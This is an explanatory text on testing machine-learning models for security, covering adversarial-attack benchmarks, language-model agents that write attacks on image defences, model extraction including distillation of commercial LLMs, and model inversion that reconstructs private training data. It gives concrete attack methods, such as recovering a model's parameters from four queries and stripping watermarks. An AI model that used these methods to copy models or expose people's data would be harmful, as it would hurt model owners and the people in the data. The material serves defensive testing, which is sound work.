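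In the AttackBench study, Cinà and colleagues found that Foolbox's version of the Brendel-Bethge attack, which moves along the boundary between classes, fooled the CIFAR-10 models on only 38% of images under the L1 norm, even with no limit on the size of the change. This code is the reference implementation of the attack, according to Foolbox's documentation.

AttackBench condenses the whole curve into an optimality score. For each image, it takes the smallest successful change that any attack in the study found. Together, these changes form the curve of an imaginary best attack. The score for a real attack is

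optimality = (A · ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (A · ε₀ − area under the best curve).

A is the accuracy on unaltered inputs, and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the best curve reaches zero. Both areas are measured from 0 to ε₀, so A · ε₀ is the area under the curve of an attack that never succeeds. Such an attack scores 0, and one that matches the best curve scores 1.

Suppose a model gets four applicants right, and the smallest changes that fool it are 0.04, 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16. Then A is 1 and ε₀ is 0.16. The area under the best curve is the average of the four distances, 0.10. A weaker attack needs 0.06, 0.10, 0.14 and 0.20. Its last distance exceeds ε₀ and counts as 0.16, so its area is 0.115. The weaker attack's optimality is (0.16 − 0.115)/(0.16 − 0.10), or 75%, although it fooled the model on all four applicants. AttackBench averages this score over several models to rank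 the attacks.

Even a score of 100% wouldn't prove that an attack finds the smallest possible change. No attack scored that high, which is a good reason to combine several.

Cinà and colleagues ran all 102 implementations on the five CIFAR-10 models but, to save computation, only 35 on the four ImageNet models. They wrapped each model in a counter and left the attacks' code unchanged. After an attack has used 2,000 passes on an image, the wrapper returns the correct answer and a gradient of zero, so the attack can't make further progress. The wrapper also saves the best point the attack reached, which removes the last-point flaw from the comparison.

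### A bug or a setting?

In the study's most striking result, the original code for the APGD attack under the L1 norm scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10, while ART's version scored about 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to the number of random starts, which is one in the original and five in ART.

This is arguably a choice of settings rather than a bug. APGD works with a fixed epsilon, so AttackBench runs it at ten values to find the smallest one that works. That leaves 200 passes for each value, enough for 100 steps. If ART ran five attempts of 100 steps, it would use 1,000 passes per value and use up its allowance after two values. ART's score would then be low mostly because the benchmark cut short its search for small changes. Its version still fooled the models on 98.8% of inputs when the size of the change didn't matter. A tester who uses one epsilon and has no limit on passes would generally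 get a stronger attack from five starts than from one.

Cinà and colleagues also made an exception for C&W, reducing its usual default of 10,000 steps because that would have exceeded the limit. A similar adjustment to ART's random starts would have made the comparison of the code itself fairer.

However, many testers never change the defaults, and most have limited computing time, so the benchmark is relevant to them. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes the ART result as a drastic loss of performance and advises practitioners to inspect an attack's code before relying on it. The advice is sound, but the 26% is evidence against ART's default under a tight budget, and only weak evidence that its APGD code is wrong.

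Other gaps are harder to explain by settings. Some versions of C&W compute two gradients separately instead of one, which doubles the backward passes without improving the result. The study also found versions of three attacks that crash under certain conditions.

Using the inventors' own code isn't a reliable fix either. On ImageNet under the L-infinity norm, the original APGD scored 39.1%, while the version in Adversarial Library, another PyTorch collection, scored 97%. The two versions use different losses by default.

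Testers can run the same attack from two libraries and compare the results. SecML-Torch makes this easier by offering its own PGD alongside those of Foolbox and Adversarial Library. Differing results show that something needs attention, but matching results are less informative because libraries can share a mistake, as four did with PGD's last point.

### Agents that write adaptive attacks

According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), the best way to test most image defences has been for a person to write code to attack each one. Few developers have the expertise to do this. Language-model agents can read, run and revise code, so they might do some of the work instead.

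Carlini and colleagues built a benchmark to test whether an agent can break image defences. It contains 51 implementations of published defences, mostly in messy research code, and 24 tidier versions written as exercises for students. The agent receives the defence's code, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget, and has to produce altered images. The agent breaks the defence if accuracy on the altered images falls below half its normal level.

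The agent works in four steps. It gets the defended model to run, makes it possible to compute a gradient, tries FGSM to see whether the gradient is useful, and then extends FGSM to an iterative attack. In the first version of the study, from March 2025, the best agent on the real defences used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It completed the first step for 31 of the 51 defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11.

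On more than half of the real defences, the agent failed before it had a gradient to attack with. In one case, it replaced a missing gradient with a stand-in that returned the sum of the pixels, which was not zero but was useless as a direction. When a defence masked its gradient, the agent never found the right fix. None of the models tested broke any of the 16 defences written for TensorFlow 1, because the models kept calling functions that don't exist in that version.

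The final version of the study (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports better results, with a combination of agents breaking 37% of the real defences and 87% of the exercises. On its own, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13%, although the two were almost equal on the exercises. Success on tidy code is therefore a poor guide to success on real code. These models are now well out of date, and current agents would probably do better.

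Agents have since developed new attacks as well as applying known ones. In *Claudini* (2026), Panfilov, Romov and colleagues had agents repeatedly rewrite attacks on language models, and the resulting algorithms beat more than 30 existing ones.

In the March 2025 tests, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so a developer could easily afford to run an agent against their own defence before releasing it. A successful attack would prove that the defence can be broken, because the developer can check the altered inputs directly. If the agent fails, it may have been unable to run the code.

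### Certified robustness

Attacks can only give an upper bound on a model's robustness. Certification proves that no change within the budget can alter the model's answer for a given input. For the lender's linear model, the slopes alone are enough to prove that no L-infinity change below 0.114 can overturn the example applicant's approval.

Deep networks need more complex methods. Some calculate limits on what each layer can output for any input within the budget. Another, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the input and returns the most common answer. Let p be that answer's share of the noisy copies. With two classes and normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, no L2 change smaller than σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the answer, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.1, the lender's model approves about 96% of the noisy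 copies of the example application. Φ⁻¹(0.96) is about 1.75, so the guarantee extends to 0.175, the same distance DeepFool found by attacking.

The two numbers match because the model is linear. On a deep network, the certified distance is usually well below the smallest change that any attack finds, and the true limit lies between them. Certification also tends to reduce accuracy or require more computing time. A smoothing guarantee covers only the smoothed model, and because the tester estimates p from a sample, it holds with high probability rather than certainty. Like an attack result, a certificate applies only to the norm and budget it was calculated for.

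## Model extraction tests: can the model be copied?

In a model extraction test, the tester collects a model's answers to many queries, builds a copy from them, and measures how closely the copy matches the original. The test uses both right and wrong answers, whereas evasion tests look for inputs that the model gets wrong.

### Accuracy, fidelity and parameters

What counts as a close copy depends on the attacker's goal. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish theft from reconnaissance. A thief wants a working product, so the copy must be accurate, meaning that it gives correct answers. Reconnaissance is preparation for an evasion or privacy attack and requires fidelity, which means the copy gives the same answers as the original, including its mistakes.

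Suppose the lender's model classifies 90 of 100 past applicants correctly, and so does a copy. If both get the same ten wrong, they agree on all 100, because there are only two possible labels. If their mistakes don't overlap, they disagree on 20 applicants, and fidelity is 80%. A copy that corrects five of the original's mistakes and adds none is more accurate, at 95%, but its fidelity is only 95% because it disagrees with the original on those five applicants.

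An attacker might also want the parameters themselves, but queries can't identify a neural network's exact parameters, because different parameters can compute the same function. In the version of the lender's model with an extra term, 4 × max(0, b − 0.5) equals 2 × max(0, 2b − 1) for every value of b, so no query can show which of them the lender uses. The strictest realistic aim is functional equivalence, in which the copy gives the same output as the original for every possible input. Even a tester who has both networks' parameters may be unable to confirm this. Jagielski and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a fast method that always works.

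### Copying the lender's model with four queries

If the lender's website displays probabilities, an attacker can copy its linear model without any training. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that each probability p gives one linear equation, because its log-odds equal the model's score:

w₁a + w₂b + w₃c + β = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The model has four unknowns, three weights and a constant, so four queries are enough.

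| Query (a, b, c) | Probability | Log-odds | Parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0.378 | −0.5 | Constant: −0.5 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.818 | 1.5 | Income: 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.182 | −1.5 | Debt: −1.5 + 0.5 = −1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | Time in job: 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 |

The result is the lender's model, s = 2a − b + 0.5c − 0.5. The attack would take four queries no matter how many applications the lender had used to train it.

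Rounding the probabilities to two decimals hardly protects the model. The four answers become 0.38, 0.82, 0.18 and 0.50, and the copy becomes 2.01a − 1.03b + 0.49c − 0.49. It gives the same label as the original for about 99.6% of applications spread evenly over the possible range. With one decimal, the figure is still about 98%, and more queries would average out some of the error. Rounding hinders the attack more when a model is very confident. A probability of 0.998 rounds to 1.00, which has infinite log-odds, so the attacker has to find inputs with less extreme probabilities.

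If the website displays only labels, the attacker can search for the boundary where the label flips. With no debt and no time in the job, it flips at an income of 0.25. With the maximum debt it flips at 0.75, and with no debt and a job time of 0.5 it flips at 0.125. Ten queries locate each of these points to within about 0.001, so the attack takes about 30 queries instead of four. Setting the weight of income to 1 gives a − 0.5b + 0.25c − 0.25, which is half the lender's score. The attacker can't recover the missing factor of two from labels, because halving a score never changes its sign. The copy therefore gives almost exactly the same labels but the wrong probabilities, such as 0.68 instead of 0.82 for the application (1, 0, 0).

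### Attacks on paid prediction services

Tramèr and colleagues tried these attacks on Amazon and BigML, which trained models for customers and answered queries for a fee. They attacked only models in their own accounts. In every case below, the copy matched the original on every input they tested.

| Service and model | Queries | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, logistic model for handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds | $0.07 |
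| Amazon, logistic model for income | 1,485 | 149 seconds | $0.15 |
| BigML, decision tree for credit risk | 1,150 | 631 seconds | Set by the model's owner |
| BigML, decision tree for a survey about steak | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds | Set by the model's owner |

A decision tree sends each input through a series of questions to an endpoint, or leaf, and returns that leaf's label and confidence value, so the attacker has no equation to solve. Because the confidence value often identifies the leaf, the attacker varies one feature at a time and searches for the points where the value changes. Each of those points is a threshold in one of the tree's questions.

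Hiding the probabilities slowed extraction but did not stop it. Copying a two-class logistic model took an average of 41 queries with probabilities and about 2,050 with labels alone. Training a copy on labels for inputs near the decision boundary took 827 queries, and the copy matched the original on more than 99% of tested inputs. Copying a small neural network took an average of about 5,400 queries with probabilities and 108,200 with labels alone, and the label-only copies were slightly worse.

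### Training a copy of a deep network

A deep network has too many parameters for this kind of equation solving, so the attacker usually collects unlabelled inputs, sends them to the target, and trains a copy on the outputs.

Probabilities make better training material than labels. If the target gives an applicant a probability p and the copy gives q, the loss is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

The lender's model gives the applicant at (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) a probability of 0.60, and this loss is smallest when q is also 0.60. If the attacker sees only the label "approve", they have to set p to 1. Training then pushes q towards 1, so the copy doesn't reflect how close the decision was.

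An attacker's queries don't have to resemble the target's training data. Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues (2018), in *Copycat CNN*, copied networks that recognise facial expressions, everyday objects and pedestrian crossings in satellite images. They queried the networks with about 3.4 million photographs from general collections and kept only the labels. This works because a classifier must assign even an irrelevant picture to one of its classes, and the label reveals something about where the boundaries between classes lie. The copies reached at least 93.7% of the originals' performance, or 98.6% with extra images from the target's field. A copy of Microsoft's commercial emotion-recognition service reached 97.3%.

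Those percentages compare scores on the task and don't measure fidelity. If the original gets 90% of test images right, a copy with 93.7% of its performance gets about 84% right. In the tests on their own networks, Correia-Silva and colleagues also gave the copy the same architecture as the target, which a real attacker might have to guess.

The Knockoff Nets attack also queries the target with unrelated images, but it uses full probabilities. The attacker described in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) doesn't know the target's architecture, its training data or even what its classes mean. They start from a network already trained on general images, which saves most of the work. According to *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), the copy can have a different architecture from the target as long as both networks were pre-trained. Other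 attacks generate their own inputs instead of collecting images, but *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) notes that they need millions of queries, compared with thousands for Knockoff Nets.

### How faithful a trained copy can be

The number of queries matters less when the attacker can also learn from images they never send. Jagielski and colleagues copied a CIFAR-10 classifier in two ways. One copy learned only from the images whose labels the attacker had queried. The other used MixMatch, which also learns from unlabelled images. The table shows each copy's fidelity on the test set.

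| Training method | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queried images only | 53.6% | 74.0% | 87.4% |
| MixMatch | 88.8% | 91.4% | 94.0% |

This was an unusually well-placed attacker, who had all of the target's training images and lacked only the labels.

A larger experiment suggests that stealing a model is sometimes little better than training one on real labels. The target was an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures, and the attacker had about 130,000 photographs from ImageNet. A copy trained on the target's outputs had the correct class among its top five guesses for 84.8% of test images, compared with 83.5% for the same network trained on the photographs' real labels and 97.2% for the target. With all 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, the gain from stealing shrank to about half a percentage point. An attacker who would have to pay doctors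 to label scans therefore has much more reason to steal than one who can get real labels cheaply.

Trained copies also seem limited in how closely they can match the target. Jagielski and colleagues gave an attacker the target's exact training data and settings on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and the copy's fidelity was about 93.4%. Fixing the random starting parameters and the order of the training data raised it only to 93.7%, and the remaining disagreement came from tiny variations in the chips' arithmetic. On adversarial examples, the inputs that matter most to someone preparing an evasion attack, fidelity without the fixed randomness was just 67%.

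How closely a copy can match its target depends on the task, though. On photographs of house numbers, a MixMatch copy trained with 4,000 queries agreed with the target 97.6% of the time. The target classified 97.4% of those pictures correctly, so the copy had few mistakes to reproduce.

### Recovering the function directly

To get past that limit, Jagielski and colleagues worked out the target's parameters from its outputs, except for differences that don't affect its behaviour. Their method uses the bends that units such as max(0, b − 0.5) create in a network's output.

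The lender's model with the extra term 4 × max(0, b − 0.5) has one bend. Suppose the attacker can see the raw score and holds income at 0.6 and time in the job at 0.2. Two queries near b = 0 give a score of 0.8 and a slope of −1. Two more near b = 1 give a score of 1.8 and a slope of 3. The lines with these scores and slopes meet at b = 0.5, where the score should be 0.3. A fifth query there returns 0.3, which confirms the bend. Any other score would mean that the range contains several bends, and the attacker would split the range and repeat the test on each part.

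At the bend, the slope for debt changes by 4 while the slopes for income and time in the job stay the same, so this unit depends on debt alone. In a larger network, the attacker repeats the measurement for every unit to recover the first layer. A few more queries show which side of its bend each unit is active on. The attacker can then recover the last layer by solving an ordinary linear problem.

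The attack took about 150,000 queries to copy a handwritten-digit classifier with 12,500 parameters, and 1.2 million to copy one with 100,000. The smaller copies matched the originals on all 10,000 test images, and the largest matched on all but two. An improved version of the attack uses some training to correct errors, and every adversarial example made on its copies also fooled the original. ART's extraction attack for two-layer networks implements the basic version.

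The attack works only if the network has a single hidden layer and the attacker can see raw scores with about 16 significant digits. Rounding the scores, hiding some of them or returning only labels would defeat it.

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) reports even closer copies, some with outputs that differed from the original's by at most 2⁻⁴⁵ on all but about one input in a billion. Proving a limit on the difference for every input was harder. One proof method failed on some networks even though the copies were nearly perfect, and another worked only on small networks.

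### PrivacyRaven

PrivacyRaven was an attempt to make extraction tests easy to run. The security company Trail of Bits announced the library in 2020 in *PrivacyRaven Has Left the Nest*, written by an intern who had worked on it as her main project. A tester supplies a function that sends an input to the model and returns a label. The library can therefore test a model built in any framework, including one on a remote server, in fewer than 15 lines of code.

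The library divides extraction into three phases. It prepares query inputs, for example from public data, trains a copy on the model's answers, and can then retrain that copy on a better-chosen subset. Testers can combine the query method from one paper with the retraining method from another. The design excludes attacks that solve for the model's parameters directly.

The output includes the copy's accuracy and its fidelity to the target. In the announcement's sample, the copy is 80% accurate and agrees with the target on 900 of 1,000 inputs.

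The label-only setting is the worst case for the attacker, so testing in it can make a service that returns probabilities look safer than it is. Trail of Bits nonetheless says that this setting produces "worst-case scenario analyses".

Trail of Bits describes PrivacyRaven as "on hiatus", both on its tools page and in the project description that Ecosyste.ms reproduces. The last code change was in July 2023. Of the general-purpose libraries covered here, only ART has both extraction attacks and recent maintenance.

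### Why extraction is hard to package as a test

An extraction test requires the developer to define a hypothetical attacker, whereas an evasion test needs only the model, some labelled inputs and a perturbation budget. In PrivacyRaven's own example, the user chooses a query limit (200), a set of starting images and an architecture for the copy, and any of these choices can change the result. With 250 queries, the CIFAR-10 copies above had a fidelity of either 54% or 89%, depending only on how the attacker trained them.

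The choice of data can make a test much easier or harder. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) used ART to run Knockoff Nets, with 60% of each dataset for training the target, 20% for the attack and 20% for testing. The attacker therefore had data from the same dataset as the target's training data, whereas the attacker in the original Knockoff Nets attack had only unrelated photographs. Architecture matters too. According to *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), earlier attacks often produced much weaker copies, particularly when the copy's architecture differed from the target's, while recent ones come close to the target's accuracy on CIFAR-10.

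A service may also return an explanation of the model's decision with its answer. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviewed 25 attacks that exploit such explanations. In one, an attacker who received gradients needed ten queries to build a digit classifier with 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 queries for an attacker who received only labels.

Lenders have good reasons to explain refusals, and a common explanation is the closest application that the model would have approved. For a refused applicant at (0.2, 0.8, 0.2), the closest in the L2 norm is about (0.505, 0.648, 0.276). The changes, 0.305, −0.152 and 0.076, are in the same proportions as the model's weights, 2, −1 and 0.5, so a single explanation reveals the whole boundary. The term "black-box" is accurate for such a service but gives very little indication of how easy it is to copy.

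The fidelity a test reaches is a lower bound on what a better attacker could achieve. High fidelity proves that the model can be copied under the stated conditions, but the result may be low only because the tester chose a poor attack.

A useful report would therefore read something like this invented example: "The attacker sent 5,000 queries in one batch and saw probabilities with two decimals. They had 20,000 unlabelled applications from a public source and did not know the architecture. Their copy was right about 84% of 2,000 held-out applicants and agreed with our model on 91%. A model trained on public loan outcomes, without any queries, agreed on 86%." The report needs the 86% baseline because two competent models of the same task agree on most inputs anyway. Here the queries raised fidelity by five percentage points, which is much less alarming than 91% agreement would be without the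 baseline. The report should also give the cost of the queries and say which inputs the tester used to measure fidelity, because agreement on ordinary applicants may not extend to adversarial examples.

### Copying language models

To copy a language model, an attacker sends it prompts and trains a smaller model on the replies. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of doing this. The target was a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the copy started as a Llama model with 8 billion, and each attack had 1,000 queries.

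Two good replies rarely use identical words, so Liu and colleagues measured fidelity with BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in two texts. On their scale, unrelated texts score about 0 and identical texts score 1. SeqKD, which trains on the replies, reached 61.1% accuracy on six sets of test questions and a fidelity of 0.337. Model Leeching, which keeps only the final answer from each reply, had almost the same accuracy but a fidelity of 0.073. QEDKS, which generates its own follow-up questions, had the highest fidelity, 0.349, with 59.1% accuracy. Two attacks with more complex training methods had lower accuracy than SeqKD.

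The comparison table has no row for the small model before the attack, so it doesn't show how much of the 61% came from the target. Perhaps little of it did, because SeqKD's accuracy stayed about the same between 100 and 10,000 queries. Model Leeching and QEDKS became less accurate with more queries.

### When distillation becomes theft

Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models that are cheaper to run. The training procedure is the same when the outputs come from a competitor's model.

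In a joint advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (September 2026) accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of doing this to American models. The agencies allege that the companies took billions of tokens (pieces of text) from models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, in millions of requests, and that this was the core of their development strategy. They also allege that the companies used resellers and proxies to get around regional restrictions and avoid detection.

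The agencies don't dispute that distillation is a standard technique, and they call it "legitimate and useful" in research. Their case rests on how the companies got access and on the terms of use they allegedly broke. Distillation isn't itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' outputs to build competing models.

Distillation is used in both ordinary training and theft, and the clearest way to tell them apart is whether the company had permission. A company that distils its own model, or one whose licence allows it, isn't stealing. A company that hides its identity to collect outputs it has agreed not to use for this purpose has a much weaker defence, even if it paid for every query. Other cases are harder to judge, such as training on chatbot replies that other people have posted online. A breach of terms may or may not count as theft in law.

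Some details in the advisory need more explanation. The list of models that Moonshot allegedly distilled includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download and build on. The advisory also dates DeepSeek's campaign for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but lists among the sources GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. These details don't disprove the accusation, but they make the lists a poor guide to which models were distilled from which.

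### Defences against extraction

The simplest defence is to return less information. In tests by Tramèr and colleagues, rounding probabilities to four or five decimals had no effect on equation solving. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened the attack, but it still worked far better than an attack on labels alone. Hiding most of the probabilities may do little to stop an attacker from training a copy. Jagielski and colleagues tested this on a model trained on a billion pictures. When it returned only its top five probabilities out of 1,000, the copies were about as good as when it returned them all.

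Rate limits work best for models that take many queries to copy. They don't help the lender, because its customers might reasonably send four queries in an afternoon. For a large model, a limit per account raises the attacker's costs, but the agencies say the Chinese companies spread their requests over many providers and routes to avoid detection at any single point. The agencies therefore recommend that AI companies, cloud platforms and resellers compare their records.

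Query detection flags customers whose inputs seem unusual. The four corner queries in the lender example would stand out, since few people have no income, no debt and no job. But if the website displays precise probabilities, almost any four ordinary applications would reveal the same parameters. Liu and colleagues found a similar weakness with language models. Two of the detectors they tested recognised the questions QEDKS generated, but the queries SeqKD took from existing collections looked much like normal traffic.

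The agencies also suggest subtly altering replies to suspected distillers so that the replies make worse training material. Liu and colleagues tested three such methods, with uneven results. One, ADS, reduced what QEDKS could learn but had little effect on SeqKD. Trace Rewriting worked more consistently but had a modest effect. According to the advisory, the accused companies try to spot such countermeasures by checking the quality of the replies they collect. A developer also has to measure the harm to honest customers who get altered replies by mistake.

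A watermark is meant to help a company detect copies of its model, but it doesn't prevent copying. The company hides a statistical pattern in the model's replies, hoping that a copy trained on them will inherit it. In Liu and colleagues' tests, this often failed. One watermark usually left no detectable trace in the copy, and another sometimes gave a weaker signal in copies trained on marked replies than in copies trained on unmarked ones. DuFFin, which instead checks a suspect model's answers to special questions, did not reliably rank copies above unrelated models. These results come from one pair of Qwen models and 1,000 queries, and a pattern might survive better in a copy trained on millions of replies.

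Attackers can try to remove a watermark by rewriting the replies before training a copy on them, but this damages the copy. With a watermark called Radioactivity, translating the replies into French and back weakened the signal but also cut the copy's accuracy from 58.1% to 48.6% and its fidelity from 0.377 to 0.088. Paraphrasing weakened the signal less and reduced accuracy by only two points, although fidelity fell by more than half.

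## Model inversion tests: what can be reconstructed from the model?

Anyone who has copied a model can also search the copy for traces of its training data. Model inversion tests measure what such a search can recover. Researchers use the name for four different attacks:

- In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a person's record and works out a missing feature, such as the debt of a loan applicant whose income they know.
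- In class inversion, the attacker produces a typical input for one of the model's classes, such as a face to go with a name.
- In record reconstruction, the attacker recovers one particular training example, such as a specific photograph.
- In text extraction, the attacker gets a language model to repeat passages that it memorised.

### Whose data an attack reveals

Record reconstruction and text extraction recover particular items from the training data, so a success exposes anyone those items describe.

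Attribute inference also concerns a particular person, but that person may never have been in the training data. Suppose someone has copied the lender's model, s = 2a − b + 0.5c − 0.5. They know that a customer's income is 0.6 and time in the job is 0.2, and they have seen a letter giving the customer's probability of repaying as 0.60. That probability corresponds to a score of about 0.4, so the customer's debt must be about 1.2 + 0.1 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.4. Oksuz and colleagues count attribute inference as partial inversion, and note that inversion can target either training records or the private inputs that people send to a finished model. Here the attack recovers an input from the customer's own application, so leaving the customer out of the training data would not have protected them.

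The information revealed by class inversion depends on what each class represents. The lender's "approve" class covers many applicants, so a typical approved application doesn't describe any particular person. In face recognition, each class is one person, so a typical input may be a recognisable face.

A reconstructed face may be recognisable without reproducing any training photograph. A model trained on 20 pictures of a woman learns what those pictures have in common, and an attack can produce a face that resembles her because it is close to their average. The attacker has learned what she looks like, which is a breach if her appearance was private, but has not recovered details from a single picture, such as a hospital bed in the background. An average can also match a record by coincidence. If three approved applicants have incomes of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, a reconstructed income of 0.7,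 the average, matches the second applicant exactly, although the attack found nothing specific to that person.

A tester can check whether the model has memorised particular photographs by keeping some photographs of each person out of the training data. If a reconstruction is about as close to the held-out photographs as to the training photographs, the model has revealed the person's general appearance. If it is clearly closer to one training photograph and shares its lighting or background, the model has probably memorised that photograph.

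### Inferring a hidden answer

In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015), Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart tried attribute inference on decision trees published on BigML. One tree was trained on a survey about steak that also asked respondents whether they had ever cheated on a partner. The attacker knew most of a respondent's other answers and tried to infer the answer to that question.

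The basic attack tries each possible value of the hidden feature and runs the model on the completed record. It weights each value by the probability that the model gives that output to someone with the person's true label, multiplied by how common the value is, and guesses the value with the largest weight. Suppose the attacker knows that a borrower defaulted, and that the lender's model would refuse this borrower if their debt were high and approve them if it were low. The model refuses 90% of people who default, and 20% of applicants have high debt. High debt gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and low debt gets 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the attacker guesses high. If only 5% of applicants had high debt, the weights would be 0.045 and 0.095, and the attacker would guess low.

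A stronger, white-box version also used the number of training records that had followed each path through the tree. BigML included these counts in downloadable trees. The paper's percentages imply that about 57 of 332 respondents admitted to cheating. Both attacks identified 12 of them, but the basic attack also wrongly flagged two other respondents, while the white-box attack flagged nobody wrongly. On a larger survey about marriage and pornography, the white-box attack again flagged nobody wrongly but found only 0.7% of the "yes" answers. Most of the people the basic attack flagged in that survey had not answered "yes".

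Overall accuracy would not have shown how dangerous the white-box attack was on the steak survey, because the attack was correct for about 86% of respondents and always guessing "no" would have been correct for about 83%.

The attacks were much less precise for people outside the training data, so the trees had revealed information specific to the respondents. The paper gives the average improvement in precision as "593×", probably a misprint for 593%, because a 593-fold gap would put precision for outsiders below 0.2%, far worse than random guessing.

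### Climbing towards a face

The same paper introduced MI-Face, a class inversion attack that needs only a person's name and access to a face recogniser. The attack looks for the picture x that will

maximise fᵧ(x),

where fᵧ(x) is the model's confidence that the picture shows person y. It starts from a black image, computes how the confidence would change with each pixel, and moves every pixel in the direction that raises it. Fredrikson and colleagues write this as minimising 1 − fᵧ(x), plus an optional term for anything else the attacker knows, such as a blurred photograph of the person. The attack can remove noise and sharpen the picture after each step. It stops when the confidence is high enough or has stopped improving.

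This is the same method as a targeted evasion attack with no limit on how much the input can change. On the lender's model, it raises income and time in the job to 1 and lowers debt to 0, where the probability of repaying is 0.88. This application gets the highest possible score, but it may not resemble anyone in the training data.

The attack worked better on faces. Fredrikson and colleagues trained three recognisers on small black-and-white pictures of 40 people, seven per person. They asked paid online workers to use the reconstructed image to pick each person out of a line-up. For the simplest recogniser, which had no hidden layers, the workers were right more than 80% of the time on average, and the most skilled were right nearly 95% of the time. The workers did worse with the two more complex networks, but still much better than chance. Rounding the confidence values could drastically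 weaken the attack, although the paper did not test attackers who adapted to it.

### Searching among realistic pictures

Adjusting an image's individual pixels to maximise a modern deep network's confidence often produces something close to noise, because such networks assign many meaningless images to a class with high confidence. Later attacks therefore search only among images that look real.

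They do this with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which has two parts. A generator turns a short list of numbers into a picture, and a discriminator tries to tell those pictures from real ones. The attacker trains both on public photographs of other people. They then leave the pixels alone and adjust the list of numbers, z, to

maximise log P(y | G(z)) − λ · R(z).

G(z) is the generated picture, and P is the probability the target model assigns to person y for that picture. R is a penalty, such as one for pictures the discriminator scores as unrealistic, and λ sets its weight. Zhang, Jia and colleagues introduced this approach in *The Secret Revealer* (2020), with an attack now known as GMI. *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* (Chen, Kahla and colleagues, 2021) introduced KEDMI, which also trains the GAN on the labels the target model gives to the public pictures.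 Other attacks change the objective.

| Attack | What it searches for | What it maximises |
|---|---|---|
| MI-Face | Pixel values | Confidence in the target person |
| GMI | One list z per picture | Log-probability of the target person, minus a realism penalty |
| KEDMI | A mean and spread of lists for each person | The same, for pictures drawn from that distribution |
| LOMMA (an addition to GMI or KEDMI) | As in the attack it extends | The target person's raw score, minus a penalty for unusual internal features |
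| PLGMI | A list z for a generator that takes the class as an input | The gap between the target person's raw score and the next highest |

Raw scores help, as they do in the attack on defensive distillation, because the gradient of the log-probability almost vanishes once the model is nearly certain.

A generator trained on faces will produce a plausible face whatever the target model contains, so a tester has to check how much of the result comes from the model. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Data Reconstruction Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, did this by training the generators on a different collection of faces. The GAN-based attacks performed only moderately worse, which suggests that their reconstructions did not come only from the outside data. In another experiment, some of the target's training pictures had a black square in one corner. An attack called DeepInversion,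 which uses no outside data, clearly reproduced the square, which must therefore have come from the model. Some other attacks did not reproduce it.

Some attacks need only the model's predicted labels. *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* (Kahla, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents BREP-MI, which starts from a generated picture that the model already labels as the target person. The attack tries points at a fixed distance around the generator input that produced the picture, and moves away from those that get a different label. When all the points get the target label, it increases the distance and repeats. This moves it deeper into the target class, where pictures should be more typical. *MIBench* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes another label-only attack, LOKT, which trains surrogate models and runs a white-box attack on them.

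### Scoring a reconstruction

The simplest score is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the pixels of the reconstruction and the original. It can rate a blurred image as better than a sharp one that is slightly out of place. If a picture has black and white stripes one pixel wide, with black as 0 and white as 1, an exact copy shifted by one pixel has an error of 1, the worst possible, while a plain grey square has an error of 0.25.

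The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares patterns of brightness and contrast, and identical pictures score 1. It can also mislead. In one of Wen and colleagues' tests, an older attack called DeepDream scored higher than PLGMI (0.346 versus 0.161), although PLGMI produced much clearer faces.

Another measure, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares the reconstructions as a group with the training pictures as a group, using features from a separate network. A lower FID means the two groups are more alike, but it doesn't show that any single reconstruction is accurate.

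Wen and colleagues propose a stricter definition of success. The attacker has to produce as many records as the training set contains. They may generate more and discard some, but may not use the real data to choose. The definition then uses two numbers:

distance = the average gap between each reconstruction and its nearest training record

coverage = the share of training records that are nearest to at least one reconstruction.

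If the lender trained on four applications and an attack returned four near-copies of one of them, the distance would be small but the coverage would be only 25%.

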